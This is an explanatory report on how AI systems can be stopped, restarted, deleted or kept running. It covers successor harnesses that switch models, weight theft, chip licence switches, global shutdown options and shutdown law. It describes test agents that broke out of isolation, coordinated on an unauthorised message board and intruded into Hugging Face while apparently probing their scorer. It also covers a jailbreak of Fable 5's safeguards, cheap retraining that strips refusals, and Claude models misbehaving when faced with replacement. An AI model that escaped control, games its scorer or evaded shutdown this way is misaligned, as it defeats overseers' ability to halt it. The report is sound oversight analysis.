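An agent could also leave a successor without copying any weights. It might install a second harness on a rented computer and connect it to the same company's model over the internet. Cutting off access to the model would stop both. But if the new harness used a different model, perhaps one that anyone can download, switching off the original would not affect it. Setting up a successor that uses a different model takes far less skill than stealing weights, and much smaller computers. Most designs for agents that accept their own shutdown don't prevent this.

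### Stolen and released weights

People can restart a model too. Anyone who has its weights and suitable computers can run it, even if they don't own it.

Copying one terabyte (8 trillion bits) of a large model's weights takes about 2 hours and 13 minutes over a connection that carries a billion bits per second. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the computers that store the weights to 10 million bits per second, copying them takes more than nine days, which gives guards a much better chance of noticing the theft. A thief who can first compress the weights to a quarter of their size needs a little over two days under the same limit. The limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. In 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, listed 38 ways to attack a developer's weights, including bribing employees and breaking into the building.

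Someone who steals a model's weights can also run the model without external safeguards, such as classifiers that screen users' requests. Perez explains that Anthropic's public model Fable 5 was the same model as the restricted Mythos 5, with classifiers in front of it that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

Meta lost control of its first LLaMA model in 2023 without anyone breaking into its systems. In February, it offered the model's weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted the weights for download on the forum 4chan. Meta could ask websites to take down links, but it could not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

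Other developers publish weights deliberately, as Alibaba did with Qwen 3.8 27B, one of the models in the ShutdownMod tests. Its 27 billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, take up about 13.5 gigabytes and fit on a good gaming computer. If Alibaba found a serious fault, it could publish a corrected version and ask people to stop using the old one, but couldn't force them to.

Someone who holds the weights can also change how the model behaves. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 retraining a version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. Afterwards it refused only about 1% of them. They did not test obedience to shutdown requests, but there is no obvious reason why training a model to accept shutdown would be harder to undo.

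Published weights also have advantages. Because nobody can recall them, outside researchers can examine the model without its developer's permission, and users can keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt or withdraws it.

### Proving that a model is gone

People who delete a model's weights have trouble proving that no copy remains, because an inspector would have to search everywhere a copy might be.

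Deleting a file usually removes only its entry in the disk's index. The contents stay until something else overwrites them. Companies also keep backups, send copies to data centres in other countries, and save versions of a model during training. If a developer has 12 copies and a 99% chance of finding and erasing each one, the chance that at least one survives is about 11% (1 − 0.99¹²). Engineers also make other models by retraining the original or by training on its answers. Whether these count as copies depends partly on how "copy" is defined.

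Developers can make it easier to eliminate every copy of a model's weights by encrypting them from the start. If every stored copy is unreadable without a key, destroying the key has the same effect as destroying all the copies. The inspector then has to check for copies of the key and for weights that someone saved unencrypted while the model was running.

For a single device, there is a way to prove erasure. Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed it in 2010 for small embedded computers, and the idea carries over to a disk:

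1. The inspector finds out how much the disk can hold, say 20 terabytes.
2. The inspector sends it 20 terabytes of random data. Random data can't be compressed, so storing all of it leaves no room for anything else.
3. The inspector asks for the data back. If the disk had kept one terabyte of weights, it would be missing one terabyte of the random data.

The inspector can request randomly chosen pieces of the data instead of reading all of it. If a twentieth of the data is missing, each request has a 5% chance of exposing the cheat, so 100 requests have about a 99.4% chance of exposing it (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). The proof fails if the disk is larger than its owner admits or can fetch the missing data from another machine, and it covers only the disk being inspected.

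Regulators have so far relied mainly on a company's word that it has deleted data and models, backed by the threat of punishment. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about face recognition and had kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and any models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos, and confirm the deletion in a sworn statement.

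The FTC has since used the same remedy in other cases. In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its app Kurbo had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete the images from its face recognition system, which had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and anything developed from them. It also had to tell other companies that had received copies to delete them.

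These orders punish companies for how they obtained or used data, and aim to stop them profiting from it. Nobody claimed that Everalbum's model would do damage if one copy survived in a forgotten backup. A sworn statement is probably adequate for an established company that has more to lose from perjury than from losing a model. But one surviving copy of a dangerous model could matter a great deal, and someone who stole a copy won't provide a sworn statement that they deleted it.

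### Reasons to keep the weights

Some people don't want the weights deleted at all, because investigators may need to run the model again after an accident to learn why it acted as it did. A company that deletes the model straight away destroys evidence, and it may have its own reasons to do so.

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of models it has used significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they express, without promising to act on them. Its reasons were that some users value a particular model, researchers may want to study old ones, and models might have interests that matter morally.

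Its other reason was safety. In tests, some Claude models had misbehaved when they faced replacement, and a model that expects to be stored may have less reason to resist than one that expects to be deleted. Palisade's results for models told that they would never run again slightly support this. But storage would not reduce the reason to resist for an agent whose only goal is to finish its current task.

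Storing a terabyte costs very little, roughly $20 a month at ordinary cloud prices. The larger cost is the risk that someone steals the weights or restarts the model too soon. Owners can reduce this risk by encrypting the weights, keeping them offline and dividing the key among several people. Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published a method for dividing a key in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it:

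1. The owner draws a straight line that starts at a height of 7, for example y = 7 + 3x.
2. Each person receives one point on the line. At x = 1, 2 and 3, the heights are 10, 13 and 16.
3. Any two people can draw the line through their points and follow it back to x = 0, where its height is 7.
4. One person alone knows a single point. Lines through that point can start at any height, so the point gives no information about the key.

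Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, but the principle is the same. The developer, a regulator and an outside investigator could each hold a share, so none could run the model alone. If two of the three later destroyed their shares, nobody could read the weights again. The decision to delete can therefore wait until the investigation is over, as long as no unencrypted copy exists.

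### Before a restart

Restarting a system does not by itself fix it. The weights are unchanged, and the agent will reread any misleading note or hidden instruction from a stranger that it saved in its files. A suspended program may also resume with plans that are out of date. If employees pay the remaining 15 invoices by hand on Wednesday and somebody resumes the payment agent on Thursday, it may pay them all again.

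The opinion article in Gulf News recommends that companies agree in advance on who may approve a restart, and warns that restarting before staff have checked unfinished transactions, records and scheduled work could let the problems continue. More generally, whoever approves the restart should be able to establish the following:

- Why the system misbehaved, and what has changed since. "We switched it off and on again" is not a change.
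- What happened to everything it had started, including payments, scheduled jobs and work it had passed to other agents.
- Exactly what will run. A digital fingerprint of the weights and the harness can confirm that they are the versions people tested, and someone should inspect the saved notes or leave them out.
- Which accounts the system will have. It should get new keys, and the old ones should no longer work.
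- Whether the stop works, including on anything that previously carried on.

The first point is often the hardest, because a model's faults may appear only occasionally. Suppose the payment agent entered wrong account numbers in 2% of its runs. Engineers change its instructions, run it 50 times on an isolated copy of the records, and see no mistakes. If the change had made no difference, the chance of this result would be 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%. They would need 149 runs without a mistake to bring that chance below 5%. The test runs must also resemble the work that went wrong, but engineers who don't know the cause can't tell which features to reproduce.

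When the cause remains unclear, operators can still restart the system with tighter limits than before. The payment agent could first prepare payments for a person to approve, then make small payments itself, and return to its old limits only after some weeks. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends loosening limits gradually like this for new agents, and tightening them again after failures. The NCSC suggests running agents during office hours, when people are around to watch them, before letting them work at night and at weekends.

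Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 after the US government restricted access to the model, citing a way of getting past its safeguards. According to Perez, the company then trained a new classifier to block that method and restored access in stages, making the model available worldwide again on 1 July. The classifier dealt with the fault that people had demonstrated, but not necessarily with every fault of that kind. Perez still treats the episode as an example of the structured reopening that current rules almost entirely neglect. He examined forty laws, standards and other instruments from the US, Europe and Asia, and found none that fully sets out what people must preserve after a stop or when the system may run again.

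## Stopping a model that runs in many places

The US government's order of June 2026 cut off Fable 5's users worldwide within about a day, because Anthropic could refuse every request to the model. Most people who might want to stop an AI system control much less of it. A warehouse operator can stop one agent, and a building's owner can cut power to the computers inside, but neither can stop the same model from running elsewhere.

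The table is ordered by scope, from a single agent to the whole internet. The times are rough estimates for cases where the people in charge are ready to act and know what to stop.

| Level | Who can act | How soon it works | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and harness | The operator | Seconds | Other copies of the harness |
| Company accounts and network | The company's security staff | Minutes | Agents that run outside the company |
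| Model | The provider | Hours | Harnesses that switch to another model |
| Data centre | The data centre's operator | Minutes | The same model in other data centres |
| Chip | Whoever issues the chip's licence | Possibly days, once such chips exist | Chips made without the switch |
| Internet | Network operators in many countries | Hours to days, if it works at all | Anything that needs no connection |

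### A harness can change models

An operator who knows where a harness is running can stop it in seconds. Being able to block only the model gives less control over the agent. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that a harness can replace its model much as a play replaces an actor with an understudy.

The change is easy because the model usually keeps no memory between requests. If one provider refuses a request, the harness can send the same task, results and notes to another. In the warehouse, a second model would read that crate 14 is halfway to loading bay 3 and send the robot the rest of the way. Programmers often build this in so that a fault at one provider doesn't interrupt the work.

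The harness needs an account with each provider it uses, or a model on a computer it can use. Blocking it everywhere therefore requires cooperation between competing companies. If a harness has accounts with five providers, and each has an independent 90% chance of recognising and blocking it, the chance that all five block it is only about 59% (0.9⁵).

Nguyen points out that a harness may be only 20 or 30 lines of code and can run anywhere on the internet, often on several computers. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that it stops. This seems too pessimistic for an ordinary company agent, whose operator knows which computer it runs on. Even shutting down the internet might not be enough, because a harness with a small model on the same computer could keep running without a connection.

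### What a company can stop

A company can cut off an agent by revoking its accounts, but only if it knows which accounts belong to which agent. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert recommends listing all the agents, dividing them into small groups and giving each one an identity on the cloud platform where it runs. Staff can then revoke one agent's access without stopping the rest. Another specialist would also monitor the proxy between agents and other services for sudden bursts of activity, unusually large downloads and repeated permission denials.

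Few companies seem ready to shut down a running AI agent. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports that the software company Kiteworks surveyed 459 security and compliance professionals and found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products, so it has an interest in the result. Vendors now advertise "kill switches" for agents. CrowdStrike claims that its kill switch can end a misbehaving agent, prevent a restart and cut off its network access, but another security company told Cybernews that the hard part is knowing which agent to stop in time.

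These controls work only on a company's own systems. A company can't shut down an agent that belongs to someone else, but it can block that agent from its systems, as Hugging Face did in July 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran the agents with reduced safeguards and meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, later investigated and found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

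OpenAI's investigation found that most of the activity came from an unreleased research model called IM1, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026). The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of one. They also got access to a limited amount of private data, and some copied private test data into a public dataset.

The dates show how long it took to connect the attack with its source:

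- **11 to 13 July.** The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems over about two and a half days.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
- **19 July.** OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems and connected it with Hugging Face's announcement.
- **21 July.** OpenAI publicly disclosed that its agents were involved.

Hugging Face's security team, helped by its own AI agents, halted the intrusion before anyone knew where it came from. Defenders can do this because they only need to find and close the accounts and connections an intruder is using. But Hugging Face could not end the intruding agents' runs on OpenAI's computers or keep those agents from trying another company. OpenAI could have ended the runs, but it did not notice the problem until six days after the intrusion was over.

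At a conference described in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, Stuart Russell made the more worrying claim that the agents had also taken control of a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. Operators normally use that infrastructure to end a run, so an agent that controls enough of it might be able to block the command to stop.

Perez cites investigators at METR and Redwood Research, who thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the automatic scorer for their test worked. Avoiding shutdown does not seem to have been the purpose of the attack.

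Homeland Security News Wire recommends "stand-down drills", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop and then checks that they have lost access and are inactive. The organisation should test agents as a group as well as one at a time. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 99.9% chance of stopping when told, at least one would carry on about 70% of the time (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰). One remaining agent could also give the others' unfinished work to new agents.

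### Withdrawing Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A model's provider can stop it in many more places than a customer can. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June 2026, and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that Friday, it received a letter from the US government ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the letter came from the Commerce Department.

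Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. By the next day, Bloomberg reported that both models were off for all customers. This included people who used Fable 5 through other companies. Outlook Respawn (2026) lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services and programming tools such as GitHub Copilot and Cursor among the places that offered it. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

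The withdrawal stopped the model quickly and apparently completely, but it is less clear whether it made anyone safer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers prompted the order by finding a way past the model's safeguards. They used it to make Fable 5 identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own small Haiku 4.5, and found that each could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, anyone who wanted this ability could have switched to another model.

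Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also says that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials knew of something worse.

The models returned in stages, after Anthropic trained a new classifier. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on Anthropic's own services the next day, 19 days after a withdrawal that had taken hours. Other companies' cloud services were to follow. Until 7 July, many subscribers could use at most half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5.

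Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming.

With better records, Anthropic might have been able to cut off only the people named in the order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. Such checks would make a future withdrawal less disruptive, but everyone would have to hand over personal information in advance to prepare for a rare event.

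### When people depend on the model

Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few businesses could have come to rely on it, and most of its users could go back to an older model. Withdrawing a model that companies had used for a year would probably be more disruptive. By then, staff who did the work by hand may have left, and companies may have lost track of some of the places they use the model.

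Darren Guccione, head of the security company Keeper, told ITPro that small firms are in the weakest position because they are more likely to depend on the same few leading models. He recommends that companies list the processes that use AI and prepare a fallback for the important ones. Gary Barlet of Illumio, another security company, suggests arranging a second provider.

This is good advice for keeping a business running, but switching automatically to another model also lets an agent carry on after the provider has halted the first one. Providers could distinguish between a fault and a safety stop in the message they send back, and companies could write their harnesses to end the run after a safety stop. A person would then decide whether another model may take over. If the first model was defective, a replacement may be safe, but if the problem is in the agent's task or saved notes,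 the replacement will have the same problem.

The disruption a shutdown causes also affects whether anyone carries it out. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, told USA Today that a company that shuts off a data centre stops all the other work there and may face angry customers and legal claims. A company that isn't liable for the damage caused by leaving the system on may have no good financial reason to turn it off.

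For example, a shutdown might cost a company £5 million, while leaving the system on has a 2% chance of causing £1 billion of damage, or £20 million on average. People as a whole would be better off with the shutdown. But if the company expects to pay for only a tenth of any damage, leaving the system on costs it £2 million on average, £3 million less than the shutdown.

### Cutting power to a data centre

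Vermeer says stopping an AI system could be "trivially easy" for someone inside the building, who can pull a plug or block the internet connection. Stopping it from outside is harder because data centres have backup power for when the electricity grid fails. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) reports two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

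Colgan and colleagues call cutting grid power a weak backstop at best. They think it would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that people can identify. Authorities would first have to find the building, and US officials could not quickly order its power cut under current law. Even with grid power off, someone might have to go in and turn off the generators.

Shutting down one data centre may not stop a model. Models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several, as Vox notes. If one site fails, the software that distributes users' requests is designed to send them to the others. If operators shut down five sites an hour apart, the model would keep answering until the last one closed, four hours after the first. To avoid this delay, they would need to shut down all five at the same time, or turn off the software that distributes requests first.

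### Chips that stop without a licence

Some researchers want to build an off switch into the chips, so that stopping a model does not depend on finding the buildings where it runs. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. In his design, the chip therefore stops unless somebody keeps renewing its permission to run.

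Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Every block controls some simple but essential function, such as sending data left or right, and works as follows:

1. When the chip is switched on, the block has an allowance of zero, so the function it controls does not work.
2. The block generates a long random number, which the chip's owner passes to an authoriser, perhaps a regulator.
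3. If the authoriser approves, it signs the number with a secret key. The signed number is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its wiring, and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the function stops until a new licence arrives.

Because the random number is different each time, nobody can reuse an old licence. The public key can check a signature but not create one, so a thief who reads it from the chip can't use it to forge a licence.

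A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. The large number of blocks makes tampering difficult. If an attacker had an independent 99.9% chance of bypassing each block without damaging the chip, they would bypass all 10,000 only about once in 22,000 attempts (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). The chances would not be independent if every block had the same design flaw, so Petrie recommends putting several block designs on each chip.

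Withholding licences would be a slow way to stop a model. Petrie suggests making licences last for days, so that a network failure does not halt chips that have permission to run. A chip that received a three-day licence just before the authoriser decided to stop it could therefore run for three more days. Because the licence limits operations rather than hours, the chip could run for 30 days at a tenth of its normal speed. Withholding licences could still stop stolen chips, or a training run that takes months, but it is a poor substitute for an emergency stop. It would also stop everything else running on the same chip as the model. Petrie mentions licences for particular models as future work.

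*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 proposals for controlling AI through hardware. It lists embedded off-switches as still needing research, because they are technically plausible but have no working prototypes. It estimates that the least mature of these mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began now, enough chips would be in use by roughly 2032 to 2034, though older chips without the switch would still work.

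Petrie's earlier *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes a quicker but weaker version, which adds licences through firmware, the basic software built into a chip. He wanted companies to be able to introduce it within a year, ideally by updating chips they had already sold, but he acknowledges that a skilled physical attack on a single point might defeat it. Under the scheme in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), an unlicensed chip could either shut down or continue at reduced capacity. Intel has already sold processors with features that customers unlock by licence, although those licences did not have to withstand a hostile government.

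*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes chip licensing as a "pause button" for AI development and warns that people might forge licences. Anyone who stole the secret signing key could instead issue as many valid licences as they liked, and the pause button would no longer stop their chips. An attacker who destroyed every copy of the key would permanently disable all the chips that needed it, including those in hospitals and banks.

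Backup copies of the key make it harder to destroy but easier to steal. If there were ten copies, each with an independent 1% chance of theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be almost 10%. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to cooperate to sign a licence, and using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft does less damage.

The rightful holder of the key could misuse it too. Ansari expects many states to reject a system that lets another government disable their chips. Sharing control among governments would help, but how much depends on the voting rule. If every government had to approve each licence, any one of them could stop all the chips by refusing. If a majority were enough, no single government could stop them, but more governments would have to refuse in an emergency.

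### Measures against a worldwide system

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm more capable than the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. No AI system has come close to doing this. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for RAND, examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice if an AI system had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe.

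One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. The explosions would produce electromagnetic pulses, which create damaging voltages in wires. At its peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a pulse could produce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long. But a windowless building with metal walls would reduce the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside. Many other details also affect the damage, so nobody can predict how many computers would fail.

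Each nuclear explosion would produce a strong electromagnetic pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the Earth's land about 150. The pulses could destroy the power grids that people depend on while leaving shielded computers working. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and respond with their own weapons.

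Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but also difficult. Vermeer considers three methods:

- **Routes.** Networks tell each other which addresses they can reach. If the largest backbone companies all withdrew this information at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. The US government would need control of most of these companies at the same moment, and many are abroad.
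- **Names.** The domain name system translates names such as those of websites into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. If all the root servers went down, most lookups would probably fail after a day, when stored copies expired. Vermeer thinks this may be the most practical of the three, but an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly.
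- **Cables.** There are more than 1,500 exchange points where networks connect, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private networks would still carry some.

Any of these would interrupt banking, emergency services, traffic control and industrial plants. People would have to organise their response to the AI system without the internet, while copies of it kept running on computers it had already reached. A shutdown could slow its spread and make it harder for the copies to coordinate, but people would still have to find and remove them.

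The remaining option is to use other AI systems. One type, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue system needs. Another would hunt for copies of the rogue system and delete them. The hunter could openly use whole data centres, while the rogue system might have to steal its computing power. But a hunter independent enough to succeed might itself be hard to control, and an off switch for the vermin would be a weakness that the rogue system could exploit.

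Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, but calls them highly speculative. He concludes that no existing global measure is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan coordinated local responses before a crisis. His study doesn't cover local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres, so it isn't evidence that they would fail. It also assumes a system that can survive without people to maintain its hardware, an ability far beyond anything the agents at Hugging Face demonstrated.

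Extreme measures would do the most damage if the diagnosis were wrong. In November 2026, technical failures disrupted Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase. IBTimes UK reports that Markwayne Mullin, the US homeland security secretary, told Fox News that an unnamed technology contact believed superintelligence could be responsible. The aviation agency's trouble was later linked to a router installation, JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Microsoft blamed a network capacity problem.

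## Who can order a stop, and how often one happens

Every way of stopping an AI system, from an emergency button to a cut cable, depends on somebody deciding to use it. People can fail to use even a simple switch, as Perez describes. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. The steps caught him, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Two pulled at him briefly and moved on, but nobody pressed the marked stop button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

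The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. One rescue doesn't prove the campaign worked, but keeping quiet about the buttons can be dangerous. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising them because it feared pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider.

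Trained people also fail to stop when they should. Pilots are supposed to break off a landing and go around if their approach is unstable, but a Flight Safety Foundation study cited by Perez found that they do so in only about 3% of such approaches.

### Four questions about any stop

Perez argues that a society has to settle four questions before it can rely on a stop: what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts. The table simplifies his answers for three cases.

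| Question | Escalator | Train | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can be stopped? | The whole machine, at once | One train, with effects on those behind it | Separate parts, none of which stops everything |
| Who may stop it? | Anyone present | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers can stop trains | The developer, the user and the infrastructure operator, each for its own part |
| On what evidence? | A danger people can see | Signals and conditions set out in rule books | Largely the company's own judgement |
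| Whose knowledge counts? | Anyone's | Passengers' and staff's | Mostly the developer's |

Someone who can see the danger needs to be able to stop the equipment. Perez imagines an agent that controls a kitchen oven and lets it overheat while only a child is at home. The child can see the danger but has no account to turn the oven off, and the account holder can't see the danger. He proposes that equipment controlled by an agent should have a clearly marked manual stop that anyone can use without a password.

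Letting anyone stop everything at an oil refinery would be dangerous, so California allows any refinery employee to recommend a shutdown on safety grounds and the qualified operator in charge of the unit to order one. A company could adopt a similar rule for its AI agents, so that a warehouse worker who notices something odd knows whom to call, and that person has the authority and the means to act.

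### How often people stop harmful AI systems

Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms involving AI. In May 2026 it held 1,480 incidents. He used 80 to develop his method and excluded another 187 because AI played only an incidental part in them. Of the remaining 1,213 incidents, 972 (80%) involved no stop of any kind.

In the other 241 cases, the system was stopped. Private organisations, usually the developer, withdrew it in 76 cases. Microsoft, for example, withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016 after it began posting racist messages. Government agencies ordered a stop in 58 cases, courts did so in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34. A technical switch built into the system stopped it in only 32, or 13%.

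Perez also asked whether anyone could have stopped the system in the 972 cases where nobody did. In 340 of them, as at Davis station, a stop was available. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but he judged that legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technical means in 126.

One of his examples of missing authority is COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented errors and racial bias, but the courts that heard challenges did not stop its use, and no other institution intervened. An example of missing technical means is a Tesla on Autopilot that drove under a white trailer in 2016, killing its driver, because its cameras did not distinguish the trailer from the bright sky.

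There is an overall majority for legal authority, but the figures differ greatly between kinds of harm. The last row of the table covers the most autonomous systems, whatever harm they caused, so it overlaps with the other rows.

| Incidents | Authority missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Harm to society | 129 | 14 |
| Harm through information | 236 | 50 |
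| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Autonomous systems | 5 | 30 |

In cases involving physical harm or autonomous systems, a legal power to order a stop would often have achieved nothing, because there was no working means of carrying out the order. But the 30 autonomous systems without a technical means of stopping them included 15 vehicles, eight robots and only six software agents, so these figures are weak evidence about agents built on language models.

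Perez classified only two of the 1,213 incidents as a system resisting a stop. In the first, in 2022, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. Cruise said the car was moving to a safer place to pull over. In the second, in 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok inserted remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated answers, and its operators' first attempts to correct it failed. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Neither case clearly shows a system acting to keep itself running. The data end before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, so they cannot show whether such behaviour has become more common since.

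### How far the figures can be trusted

Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify every incident using definitions he had fixed beforehand. He settled their disagreements with a set procedure that included his own rulings on hard cases.

The models agreed in 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, if anything. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, since two coders who each picked "no stop" at random four times in five would agree about 65% of the time. The models agreed in only 60% of incidents on whether a stop had been feasible. Agreement also does not guarantee accuracy. Perez deliberately chose 24 difficult incidents on which the models agreed, re-examined them, and changed the classification in five.

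The finding that most incidents involved no stop holds up well despite these problems. Of the 677 incidents that both models classified identically, 83% involved no stop. Resolving the disputed cases the other way would raise the overall share from 80% to about 86%.

The finding about missing authority is much less secure. Perez's rules automatically treated AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, on the grounds that the main thing missing was a duty to remove it. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases of missing authority. If all 249 were counted as technical gaps instead, because nobody can reliably screen out such content in advance, authority would be missing in only 257 of 632 cases, or 41%. Perez acknowledges that the result depends heavily on this choice, though in his own test, which reclassified 78 cases, 68% of cases were still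 legal gaps.

It is also hard to decide what counts as a "stop". Perez counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian in 2018. He does not count a shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots within days of one colliding with a small child, because the harm was already over. That reasoning could also exclude the Uber case, since the pedestrian was already dead when the tests were suspended.

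The database also contains only reported incidents, which may make built-in switches look less useful than they are. If such switches prevented harm in 900 out of 1,000 dangerous situations and nobody reported those 900, the database would contain only the 100 failures. So the 80% figure describes reported incidents and does not mean that four in five attempts to stop an AI system fail.

### What the law requires

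Only seven of the forty laws, standards and policies in Perez's survey contain a binding requirement to stop something or to make stopping possible. They are the EU AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, a Vietnamese law and a Californian law on labelling AI-generated content. Only the EU law, one of the Korean laws and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a running system. The other four provide for measures such as suspending a service or withdrawing a customer's licence to use a system.

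The table compares the three with two American bills.

| Law or bill | Main requirement | Who can order or carry out the stop | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | High-risk systems must have a stop | The person assigned to oversee the system | Enacted, but start postponed |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Companies must obey a shutdown request unless they have good cause not to | The head of any central government agency | In force |
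| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident | Developers, providers and state agencies | In force |
| California's SB 1047 | Developers must be able to shut down a model completely | The developer | Vetoed in 2024 |
| US AI Kill Switch Act | Developers must be able to slow, suspend or shut down powerful systems | The Secretary of Homeland Security | In a House committee |

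Article 14(4)(e) requires that an overseer be able to interrupt a high-risk system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". High-risk systems include some used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed it to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

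Even then, no public authority will be able to order the overseer to press the button. A separate article requires organisations that use a high-risk system to suspend it if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk. They must make that judgement themselves, often with little information beyond what the provider has given them. Public authorities can restrict or recall systems and models, but mainly by controlling whether companies may offer them on the market.

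Korea has nearly the opposite arrangement. The head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, but companies are not legally required to build the means to carry it out. The science minister can only recommend that they do. A company could therefore receive an urgent request it has no way to fulfil, and might argue that this is good cause for not complying. Perez also doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and no organisation is dedicated to using it.

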